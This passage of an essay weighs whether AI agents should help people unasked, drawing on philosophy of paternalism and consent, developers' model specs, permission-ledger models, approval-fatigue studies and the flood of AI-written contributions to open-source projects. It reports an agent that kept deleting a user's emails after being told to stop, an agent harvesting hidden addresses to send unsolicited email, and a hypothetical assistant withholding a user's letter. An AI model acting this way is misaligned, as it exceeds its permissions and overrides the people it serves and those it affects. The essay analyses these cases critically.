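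The switching comes close to meeting Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism. It overrode a choice, and the users hadn't agreed to it. Dworkin also requires that the person's own good be the only reason. OpenAI gave that reason, but a company facing a lawsuit has others. A notice at the moment of the switch, with a way to switch back, would have removed most of the interference, but it would also have let someone in real danger decline the safer model.

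The complaints aren't enough to show whether the switching did more good than harm. People who disliked it had a reason to post about it, while someone in distress who got a better answer might not have known that the model had changed. Altman effectively admitted that there were many false alarms. How many false alarms are justified to prevent one death is a moral question, and people could accept the switching for users in acute distress but reject it for users who are merely sad.

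### Paternalism looks better for other people

People are more willing to accept this kind of help for others than for themselves. In *Endorsing Help for Others That You Oppose for Yourself*, Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017) ran nine experiments comparing paternalistic aid, which restricts the recipient's choices, with what they call agentic aid, which leaves the choice to the recipient. Banning certain foods or giving a poor person food instead of cash is paternalistic, while printing calorie counts is agentic.

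Participants thought paternalistic aid worked better for people who seemed less mentally capable, and gave more of it to people described as relatively incompetent. Since most people think they are more capable than others, participants also expected it to work better on others than on themselves. In one experiment, people surveyed the day after Thanksgiving dinner thought restrictive anti-obesity policies would be more effective for themselves than people surveyed the day before did.

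This is a problem for anyone who writes a benevolent goal for an agent, because the person writing the goal usually has other people in mind. An operator may sincerely approve of an agent that cancels strangers' subscriptions to save them money, and be furious if somebody else's agent cancelled hers. She could check for the bias by asking whether she would accept the same treatment from a stranger's agent. (The check won't catch everything, because she may want different things from the people the agent helps.)

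However, the finding doesn't prove that paternalism is wrong. The two attitudes are inconsistent, but people might be too strict with others or too lenient with themselves. The Thanksgiving result suggests that some of the error comes from people's overconfidence about themselves. A defender of paternalism could accept the research and conclude that we should all tolerate more paternalism.

The last of the nine experiments is harder to reconcile with the case for unrequested help. Participants judged people who received paternalistic aid to be less mentally capable than people who received agentic aid. Help that restricts choices can therefore make recipients seem less capable, even when it works. This could create a cycle, since people who seem less capable attract more restrictive help.

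### The developers' rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new version's passage on paternalism. According to that passage, following instructions only literally wastes a model's abilities, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may consider how the user would respond if shown overlooked facts or given a chance to think again.

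The Spec gives an example similar to the resignation letter, in which a user might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it is not allowed to act as though the user has already changed their mind, even if it expects them to. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people who are being idiots, then letting them be idiots. He also reports that the model should check with the user when it sees a new opportunity they might want. So for users, OpenAI mostly rejects the strong version of helping unasked and prefers that the model ask first.

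Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. It wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing while helping them on their own terms and respecting decisions that are theirs to make. If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic says Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

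The passages on autonomy and paternalism are mainly about users, who give the model instructions to interpret, whereas a stranger who receives an unrequested email has given it none. Other passages do cover outsiders. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the value OpenAI calls care, the model should attend to the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant social and professional norms. An agent that follows the norms of an open-source project would presumably read its contribution policy first. Anthropic wants Claude to care about the people its actions affect as well as those it talks to. It also distinguishes between Claude not causing harm itself and Claude stepping in to prevent harm nobody asked it to address, and it wants many limits on stepping in.

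OpenAI also treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and does not want its models to pursue it autonomously, partly out of respect for human autonomy (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). This rule counts against a model that takes up charity on its own initiative. It applies much less to an agent like those in the AI Village, because a person assigned the goal and the agent is following instructions.

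How well these rules protect outsiders also depends on who can change them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can alter, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow it. Firm limits remain where OpenAI thinks people need protecting. But according to Mowshowitz, the October update moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the top level, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, to one that a user can explicitly override. The assessment he got from Claude Opus was that this changed little in practice, since users could already do much the same. Still, an agent's principal can switch off a default that might have protected someone the agent is helping against their will.

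## The case for asking first

Suppose a woman goes on holiday, and a neighbour who keeps her spare key for emergencies lets himself in every few days to water her plants. He breaks nothing, the plants do better than they would have, and she never finds out. Many people would still think he should have asked. If they are right, consent matters for some reason besides the woman's welfare, which he slightly improved.

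The calculation that favoured helping without asking assumes that the only reason to ask is to find out what someone wants, so an agent that already knew wouldn't need to ask. Supporters of asking first can agree that questions are useful for this, but most of them also think that a yes gives the agent permission, which a correct guess can't do.

### What a yes changes

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consenting as using a normative power, which is a power to change what other people are permitted to do. A surgeon normally may not operate on a conscious patient who hasn't agreed, however much the operation would help her. Once she agrees, he may, even though her illness hasn't changed.

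Consent is a power, and a power has its effect only if its holder uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to a medal for someone who didn't win but would have won under other conditions. The philosopher Manson argues that nobody can consent in the mind alone. If a user would be happy for her assistant to cancel her gym membership but has told nobody, she hasn't consented. The assistant can't consent for her, even if it can predict that she is willing.

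One person's consent also doesn't cover everyone an agent's actions affect. Sage agreed to let the AI Village's agents send email, but it couldn't consent for the recipients. Similarly, a user can let an agent rearrange her week, but her permission doesn't extend to the colleagues whose meetings move.

All this applies only where the person had a right to refuse. An agent needs permission to enter someone's account, spend her money or read her messages, but it is much less clear that anyone needs permission to write to an address its owner has published. (The addresses that Claude Opus 4.5 extracted from code changes are a harder case, because their owners had chosen to hide them.) So a defender of asking first needs another reason to object to unrequested messages. One possible reason is that they burden someone for the sake of a benefit she could do without.

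### Gold from the sky

In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or contact them, so he flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky admits he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk if Wealthy had been able to ask.

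Shiffrin thinks Wealthy is still answerable for the broken arm and can't offer the gold as his excuse. But a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to drag him out of deep water, because drowning is a worse harm. Shiffrin concludes that preventing a greater harm can justify harming someone who hasn't consented. It is much harder to justify the harm by a "pure" benefit, one that neither removes nor prevents a harm. She would object to a surgeon who harmed an unconscious patient to give her a superb memory, even if the patient benefited overall.

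This distinction separates cases that we would treat alike if we only added up benefits. An agent that warns a shop owner about her exposed customer records is trying to prevent a harm, so it may reasonably take up some of her time. An agent that sends her a compliment offers a pure benefit. The line can be hard to draw, though. Someone could describe slow code as a harm to everyone who waits for it, or gold as relief from poverty, which is presumably why Shiffrin made her islanders well off.

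A critic might say that Wealthy owes Unlucky his medical bills but was still right to make the flight, since it made so many people rich. If so, an operator could send unrequested help as long as she paid for the damage. That rule would at least change operators' incentives, because maintainers usually get nothing for reviewing bad pull requests.

### Whether "she would have agreed" is enough

Wealthy could also argue that any sensible islander would accept a small risk of a broken arm for a good chance of $5 million. He would be appealing to hypothetical consent, the agreement people would have given if asked under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on something like it when they give blood to an unconscious patient, and few people think this is wrong.

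Enoch sets out two objections to hypothetical consent. The first is that it isn't consent, because nobody has exercised the power to consent. The second is that it adds no justification. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to go on living, her wish to live already justifies the transfusion. The same objection applies to an agent that fixes a bug because the maintainer "would have said yes". She would have said yes because the bug was holding up her release, and that was already a reason to fix it.

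Enoch answers the second objection with the example of an unconscious Christian Scientist, whose religion leads her to reject transfusions. A doctor who withholds one does so because she is deeply committed to her religion, whether or not it is true, and he would have the same reason to withhold one from a Jehovah's Witness, whose beliefs are quite different. So what a person would have agreed to can matter in its own right, as a sign of her deep commitments.

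This leads Enoch to divide autonomy into two concerns. Non-alienation means that a person's life fits her deep commitments, and hypothetical consent can help with this. Sovereignty means that she has the final say over matters that are hers, and hypothetical consent is irrelevant to it. His example is a daughter who won't pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. Her refusal doesn't threaten his deep commitments, but once he has insisted, the decision about the salt is his and she has overridden it.

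The assistant that holds back a resignation letter until morning is in the daughter's position. It may be right that its user wouldn't want to resign when calm, and it could even claim to serve her deeper commitments, but it isn't respecting her decision to send the letter.

What sovereignty requires is less clear when the person hasn't decided anything. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. An agent that predicted his answer perfectly would still upset him by acting on the prediction. Help can therefore be unwelcome when the agent doesn't ask first, even if the person would have accepted it. Enoch suggests that in such cases we may need to consider what an ideal adviser would recommend for the colleague, and the adviser would presumably recommend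 asking him.

Shiffrin is more suspicious of hypothetical consent. Her paper is mainly about the decision to have children, who can't agree to being born, and she lists four features of that decision that make guesses about consent a poor justification:

- leaving things alone would do nobody great harm;
- acting might lead to severe harm;
- the person can't easily escape the result;
- the guess doesn't draw on anything about that particular person.

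A cold email from an agent usually has the first and last of the four features, but the recipient can delete it and it does little harm. Moving a stranger's savings into a better account might have all four.

### Trivial costs

Reading an email takes a minute, which is a much smaller burden than a broken arm. People impose burdens this small on each other all day without consent, by saying good morning or pointing out an untied shoelace. A rule requiring consent for every small burden would also prohibit asking, because a question takes time to read and nobody has consented to receive it. Defenders of asking first therefore have to allow some small burdens, and it would be odd to allow a one-minute question but never a one-minute favour.

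Their best response is that small favours add up. If sixty agents each send a maintainer something that takes a minute to read, she loses an hour, even though each operator took only a minute of her time. Wealthy's flight, by contrast, was a rare event. But asking first doesn't solve this problem, since reading sixty questions would take up much of the same hour. It does help when the favour would take far more of her time than the question, as with a pull request that takes half an hour to review.

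### Quong on the judgement behind the help

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong gives another reason for asking, one that doesn't depend on harm. He tells Marshall in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection* that paternalism means trying to benefit someone at least partly out of a negative judgement about their ability to decide well if left alone. He thinks treating competent adults this way is presumptively wrong because it is inconsistent with their status as free and equal. Strong enough reasons can override the presumption, and it doesn't cover young children or people with very serious mental disabilities.

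Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference with the person's liberty or autonomy, while Quong's depends on the helper's motive. Quong stresses that paternalism needn't be coercive. He thinks a state that subsidises worthwhile activities is often paternalistic, because it seems to assume that citizens with their fair share of resources wouldn't choose well by themselves.

On this account it matters a great deal why an agent didn't ask. If it skipped the question because few people answer email, it made no judgement about anyone's competence. If it skipped the question because the user would have given the wrong answer, it acted paternalistically even if it only dropped some restaurants from a list. Rob Pike's thank-you email wasn't paternalistic in this sense, whatever else was wrong with it. (Whether a program can hold a judgement about someone is debatable, but the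 people who design it certainly can.)

An obvious objection is that some negative judgements are true. If a user has fallen for three swindlers this year, it seems strange that an agent could wrong her just by acting on a well-supported belief that she is bad at spotting them. Quong can answer that a great enough danger outweighs the presumption, but then he differs from moderate paternalists only in degree.

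Jason Hanna, who defends paternalism in a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that insult is a strong objection to it. People get used to paternalistic rules, and hardly anyone now feels insulted by seat-belt laws. This doesn't refute Quong, whose claim is about moral status rather than hurt feelings, but it does show that resentment is an unreliable test.

Fox (2019) argues that good intentions partly excuse people who interfere without justification, but that the interference can still undermine the status of the person they care about. Schroeder, Waytz and Epley found that observers think less of people who receive paternalistic aid, which suggests that interference can have this effect.

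### A ledger of permissions

Engineers have their own version of the idea that willingness isn't consent. In the model by Tang and colleagues, an agent keeps its beliefs about a user separate from a ledger of what the user has actually authorised. The ledger records which objects, purposes and actions a permission covers and when it expires. It changes by the rule

κ′ = *K*(κ, *a*, *f*)

where κ is the current ledger, *a* is the agent's latest action, *f* is a permission event that the system has verified, and κ′ is the new ledger. *K* is the fixed procedure that works out the update. Only verified consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal of permission counts as a permission event.

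Suppose a user has accepted her assistant's last forty suggestions for moving meetings. The assistant should become more confident that she will like the next one, but it has no more permission than before, because she approved forty particular moves and never said that it could move meetings by itself.

At each moment the agent picks one of four modes. It can stay silent and keep watching, which leaves it free to step in later. It can ask what the user wants or ask for permission. It can assist by giving information or a draft that the user can reject. Or it can act by using tools, committing resources or changing something in the outside world. Tang and colleagues warn that these modes don't form a simple scale of increasing autonomy, since a suggestion can steer people's choices and a question adds to their mental work.

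An action is available only if the ledger permits it and the agent puts the probability of a severe loss below a set limit. No benefit, however large, can make up for missing permission, which is the main difference from a model that weighs lack of consent against an action's benefits. The ledger always permits silence, and an agent that doesn't know whether it has permission may still be able to ask.

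A ledger works only if software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

The model also covers only an agent and its user. If an operator authorises an agent to email strangers, the ledger can permit every email even though none of the strangers has agreed to anything. To protect them, the ledger would need entries that only they could make.

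### What a question is worth

Tang and colleagues also give a formula for the value of asking. If the answer comes back at once, asking is worth

E[*r* + γ*V*(*b*′, κ′)]

E is the average over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. The immediate effect of asking, including the bother to the user, is *r*. *V* is the value of the best action available afterwards, given the agent's updated beliefs *b*′ and ledger κ′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less.

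If the bother is the only immediate effect, a simpler formula gives the value of the information:

E[*V*(*b*′, κ′)] − *V*(*b*, κ) − *C*

The value of asking a question is how much better the agent expects to do with the answer than without it, minus the cost *C* of asking. A question has no value as information if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. If an agent asks "Shall I tidy your files?" but would tidy them whatever the user said, the question wastes the user's time, although Tang and colleagues allow that a question can also have value as politeness.

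Suppose help has a value of 10 to someone who wants it and −20 to someone who doesn't, and asking a question has a value of −1. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants the help.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Silence is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, because the agent helps only if the answer is yes.

So it should ask. The same sums for other probabilities show how wide the range is in which asking is best:

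| Chance that help is wanted | Act | Stay silent | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 30% | −11 | 0 | 2 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 0 | 8.7 |

Asking is better than saying nothing when the chance that the person wants the help, *p*, is above 10%. Acting without asking is better still only when *p* is above 95%, because the expected damage from unwanted help, 20 × (1 − *p*), is then smaller than the burden of the question. The size of the benefit doesn't affect the 95% threshold, because someone who wants the help gets it either way.

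Above 95%, an agent that asks only to find out what people want should act without asking, while one that needs their consent should still ask. The second agent loses a little by asking, but in this example never more than 1, the penalty for the question. If consent matters at all in itself, that loss seems small enough to accept.

The result is very different for small favours. Suppose a thank-you note is worth 1 to someone who wants it. Asking "May I thank you?" subtracts 1, so asking is never better than staying silent, even if the person is certain to say yes. The agent's choice is therefore between sending the note without asking and leaving the person alone. Someone who insists on asking first has to give up notes like the one Laurie Blake enjoyed.

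The calculation assumes that everyone answers immediately and honestly. If only 30% of the people who want the help reply, asking in the main example is worth 0.8 instead of 5, and acting is better once the chance that help is wanted exceeds about 70%. If fewer than about 17% reply, staying silent is better than asking. A late answer has a similar effect when the help is urgent.

### When people say yes without meaning it

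People may not answer honestly when asked, because refusing can be awkward. Flynn and Lake found that strangers were more willing to fill in a questionnaire than expected, and attributed this largely to the discomfort of saying no. They studied requests for help, not offers, but turning down a kind offer can be similarly uncomfortable because it can feel ungrateful. If a quarter of the people who don't want the help say yes out of politeness, the value of asking in the example drops from 5 to 3.

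A machine's offer of help may be easier to refuse, but the offer alone can hurt. Harari and Amir found that offering help was no less threatening than providing it. An agent that repeats its question when nobody answers adds to the pressure.

People also say yes without reading the question. Researchers call this consent fatigue or approval fatigue, and most of the evidence comes from agents that ask their own users before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The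 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. But if people in the worked example accepted unwanted help as often as the testers accepted dangerous commands, asking would be worth −1.9, almost the same as acting without asking.

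The results of Yan's experiment are more mixed. In it, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. They were selective, since 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. They may have approved some actions because they liked the help. Participants in another group saw only ten prompts, because a model screened the rest, and they approved the same seven actions 46.1% of the time. So there was no sign that extra prompts made people less careful over a session of about eleven minutes.

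People approve actions carelessly because of fatigue, and also because they often can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, it might show a routine-looking command to run a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files.

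In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. The permission ledger will record a lasting permission whenever someone clicks that button, even though the system can't verify that she meant to give one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust.

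Agents could ask fewer and better questions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but they are also easier to judge than a long series of commands. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control. Standing permissions could also reduce the number of questions, but participants in Yan's study who wrote such rules mostly told the agent to ask.

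## The case for helping only people who have opted in

Approval prompts wear people out because the agent keeps asking. An agent that helps only people who have opted in relies on standing permission, which a person gives in advance to cover future help. It sends nothing to anyone else, not even questions. Of the four positions, only this one guarantees that the agent won't contact a stranger who wants nothing to do with agents.

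### What people sign up for

The simplest way to opt in is through a request form, like the one the AI Village's agents built at the end of their kindness week. Someone describes a problem and an agent works on it. But a form doesn't help people who don't know they have a problem. They can instead give standing permission, approving a kind of help once and letting the agent look for occasions to give it.

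A maintainer might put this in her contribution guide:

> Agents may send fixes for issues labelled "agents welcome", at most two a week from all agents together, until 30 June.

The label sets the scope, and the guide lets agents send finished fixes without proposing them first. The expiry date protects her if she forgets the notice or her project changes, and she can withdraw the permission earlier by deleting the sentence. Withdrawal works only if the agent rereads the guide just before sending anything, since she may have changed it after the agent started work.

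Many websites already do something similar for security flaws by publishing a small file called security.txt, which gives strangers an address for reporting them. The standard for the file requires an expiry date.

Companies can offer finer settings to the users of their own assistants. One user might want only suggestions, while another lets the assistant move meetings but not spend money. Harari and Amir cite a survey by Meurisch and colleagues in which people's expectations of proactive AI varied with their personality and background, so a single level of initiative is unlikely to suit everyone. Strangers have no settings page that covers every agent. They need a public place to record their permission, and agents need to check it before helping. The permission ledger could then hold entries made by the recipients themselves.

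### Ten agents and one inbox

Opt-in has its strongest case where many agents can reach the same stranger. Suppose that reading a message costs a maintainer one minute, and that the *n*th message she receives is worth 1.5/*n* minutes to her. The value falls because a second thank-you means less than the first, and a second report of the same bug tells her little. After *N* messages, her net gain in minutes is

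1.5 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*) − *N*

Each agent thinks its message is the first, so it expects to leave her half a minute better off.

| Messages | Gain the agents expect, in total | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | −5.6 |

Even if the agents have judged her tastes perfectly, they don't know how many other agents are writing to her, because only her inbox shows that. If they knew there were ten of them, each could write with a one-in-ten chance, which would leave her about 0.2 minutes ahead on average. If she sets a cap of one message instead, she ends up 0.5 minutes ahead, and the agents don't need to know anything about each other.

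*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) describes the same problem in software as a tragedy of the commons. People overuse a shared resource, in this case reviewers' time, because each of them gets the benefit and bears only a little of the harm. The paper's proposals build on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities preserved shared fisheries and pastures. One of her principles is to define clearly who may use the resource, which an opt-in list does. Such a list wouldn't remove every cause of the problem, though. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, also blames metrics that people can game and companies that demand speed.

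### A crowd of one-time contributors

Open-source software is the best place to test this argument, because its maintainers receive large numbers of AI-written fixes and bug reports, mostly offered as help. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled as slop. They found 1,786 in 76 projects by the end of July 2026. The monthly count rose from 62 in January to 342 in May and stayed above 320 in June and July.

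Those pull requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom had opened only one. Click, a Python library, received 291 from 256 people. Two-thirds of the flagged requests in the whole sample linked to an existing issue, so their senders had some reason to think the project wanted a fix. Maintainers rejected 76 as duplicates of requests that were already open. This looks a lot like the example of the ten agents above, with each sender adding one message without knowing about the others.

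The count is a lower bound because most projects may never label slop, and two projects supplied about 42% of it. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers that suggests a much larger burden. Respondents estimated that about one in four pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated, and nearly one in three on projects with more than 50 contributors. These estimates probably overstate the amount of bad help, since the category includes good code written with AI. Maintainers of the large projects named burnout as their main worry.

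### When the help gets better

The experience of curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, suggests that bad code is only part of the problem and that better models would not remove the need for an opt-in list.

From 2019 curl paid people who reported security vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of the reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a news site about Linux, says this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

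Then the reports improved. By April, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). About 15 to 16% of reports again identified real vulnerabilities, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. These figures imply that curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities per week as it had the year before.

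That was good for curl's users but hard on the people who had to deal with the reports. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), published in May, describes more than one report arriving a day and Stenberg spending almost every working day on them. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said each report takes hours to days of work. Better reports take longer to assess and rarely contain a fix, and several people running the same tools send in duplicates. He also cited an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of one business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and checking them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in wages, about 400 times as much as the scan.

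In July 2026 curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing features. One report came by private email, and Stenberg ignored it. When the project reopened in August, seven reports arrived in the first week, fewer than the maintainers had feared, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026).

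This is the best evidence that a recipient can refuse useful help for a while and be glad to have done so. But the refusal could have harmed curl's users if an attacker found a flaw in July that a volunteer would otherwise have reported. Stenberg wrote that it was too early to know whether this had happened, but that he would be surprised if it had.

### Letting in people the project knows

Few projects want to refuse everyone, so maintainers and the code-hosting site GitHub have been working out whom to admit. In February 2026, GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who can already change the code directly (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*). In June, it let projects also restrict new issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, to collaborators (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). Chiang is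 more worried by this change, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems.

GitHub also lets projects limit outside contributions without blocking them entirely. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) explains that a project can set how many pull requests each outsider may have open at once and exempt trusted contributors through a bypass list. Since late October, projects can also automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough work accepted. GitHub has introduced daily limits per account for private vulnerability reports too, but has kept the thresholds secret, according to *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Projects can also cap the total number of vulnerability reports they receive in a day.

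The total cap handles the case of the ten agents much better than a limit per sender. At Click, where 256 people opened 291 flagged pull requests, a limit of one open request per person would have stopped very few of those requests. That limit would do more against an account like the one that opened twelve requests at DataFusion in under three hours.

Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops the terminal program Ghostty, went further with a system called Vouch. As Willison (2026) describes in *Vouch*, someone the project trusts must vouch for a contributor, and the project can "denounce" people to block them. Each project decides who can vouch and on what grounds. According to Vouch's description on ecosyste.ms, Hashimoto's reason is that the effort of contributing no longer works as a filter. In effect, the project opts in to particular helpers. An agent could still contribute through a vouched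 person, who would have a reputation to lose.

All of these lists put newcomers at a disadvantage. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on well-meaning first-time contributors, which is why GitHub leaves them optional. Being on a list is also weak evidence of good intentions. Chiang points out that the malicious code in xz, a widely used compression tool, came from a developer the project already trusted.

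A project may be able to filter contributions without restricting who can send them. For ordinary code changes, curl's maintainers don't spend time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated test jobs, and Chiang reports that they therefore haven't needed to restrict pull requests. Tests are good at catching broken code, but they don't show whether the maintainers want a working feature, or whether they were saving a bug for a student to fix.

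Many projects have no finished policy on AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, according to Zorz, about a third formally allowed AI-assisted contributions and one in ten banned them. Of the 221 large projects Chiang counts on a site that tracks AI policies, 24 ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accept them on conditions, such as that the sender discloses the AI or a person has reviewed the code. Some maintainers would lose a great deal from a ban. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library. Early AI fixes were wrong or superficial, but over the past year they have mostly been close to right. People who once could only report a bug can now also send a fix.

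### What spam law covers

Legislators had to choose between opt-in and opt-out rules for marketing email more than twenty years ago, and Europe and the United States chose differently. The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 generally requires a person's consent before anyone sends them direct marketing by email. But a business may email its existing customers about similar products if each message gives them an easy way to refuse.

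The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets anyone send commercial email until the recipient objects. The sender must provide a working way to opt out and honour a refusal within ten business days. This protects people fairly well against a persistent sender, but it still lets every new sender send a first message. If ten thousand operators each write to a maintainer once, she has ten thousand messages to read, even if every operator respects her refusal.

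A thank-you email from an agent probably falls outside both laws. CAN-SPAM's rules for commercial email apply when a message's primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, and praising a programming language doesn't do that. The ePrivacy Directive doesn't define direct marketing, but in *StWL Städtische Werke Lauf*, a 2021 case about advertisements in email inboxes, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the communication had a commercial purpose. The British regulator reads its version of the rule more broadly, to cover charities promoting their aims. An email that thanked someone and invited them to follow the AI Village might therefore count as marketing in Britain.

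The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can restrict how an organisation collects and uses a person's email address even if the email isn't marketing. GitHub's acceptable use policies forbid using information from the site to send its users unsolicited email, which seems to cover the addresses that Claude Opus 4.5 took from code changes. But an operator with a benevolent goal still faces fewer legal limits than whoever runs the iLands agents that ask for money, even though an email from either takes just as long to read.

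A single opt-out list for all senders is a possible compromise, but dishonest senders could abuse it. The US has one for telephone marketing, the National Do Not Call Registry, which exempts charities. Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission to consider one for email, and in 2004 the commission advised against it. It expected spammers to ignore the list, or even use it as a source of working addresses, as long as nobody could reliably identify who had sent a message. Dishonest senders could also misuse an opt-in list, but the people on it have at least asked for some of what they get.

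### The people who never sign up

The main objection to opt-in is that people who would gladly accept help don't get round to asking for it. The best-known evidence is from Madrian and Shea (2001), who in *The Power of Suggestion* studied an American company that in April 1998 began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they refused. Of the employees hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up, even though the earlier group had had longer to join.

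The employees could choose freely under both rules, and the plan hadn't become more generous, so at least a third of them must have done whatever the default was. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the default savings rate of 3% and the default fund. If people haven't signed up for an agent's help, or haven't refused it, it is therefore hard to tell whether they want it.

Later research suggests that the first figures overstated the benefit of automatic enrolment. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) followed nine American workplace plans and accounted for people who changed jobs or withdrew their savings when they left. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income. An operator who switched an AI agent from opt-in to opt-out would probably see a similar jump in the number of people helped, and could easily assume that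 the amount of good done had risen just as much.

Take-up can also be low for benefits worth a lot to the people who miss them. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-up and Targeting*, ran an experiment with 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for SNAP, the American programme that helps people buy food, but hadn't enrolled. Only 6% of those who were left alone signed up over nine months. An agent that waits for people to opt in may reach an even smaller share, because far fewer people have heard of it than of SNAP.

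The cost of these misses depends on how many people want the help. Take the earlier favour that saves an hour for each person who wants it and wastes 20 minutes for everyone else. Suppose that one in ten of the people who would welcome it sign up under opt-in. Under opt-out, suppose that half of the people who don't want it remember to refuse. Among 1,000 people, the net gain is:

| People who would welcome the favour | Opt-in | Opt-out |
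|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 hours | 183 hours |
| 50 | 5 hours | −108 hours |

Opt-out does better than opt-in whenever more than about 16% of people would welcome the favour, so opt-in loses most of the good an agent could do with a popular favour. But these calculations are for a single agent. If ten agents each kept their own opt-out list, anyone who didn't want help would have to refuse ten times, while those who did want it would gain little from getting the same favour again. A pension plan doesn't have this problem because an employee has only one employer to enrol her.

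### Reaching them anyway

Supporters of opt-in can reply that people need to hear about the service. In the Pennsylvania experiment, another group got a letter saying they were probably eligible, and 11% enrolled. A third group got the letter and an offer of help with the application, and 18% enrolled. The letter alone nearly doubled take-up, and the letter and offer together tripled it, although even then more than four in five people didn't enrol.

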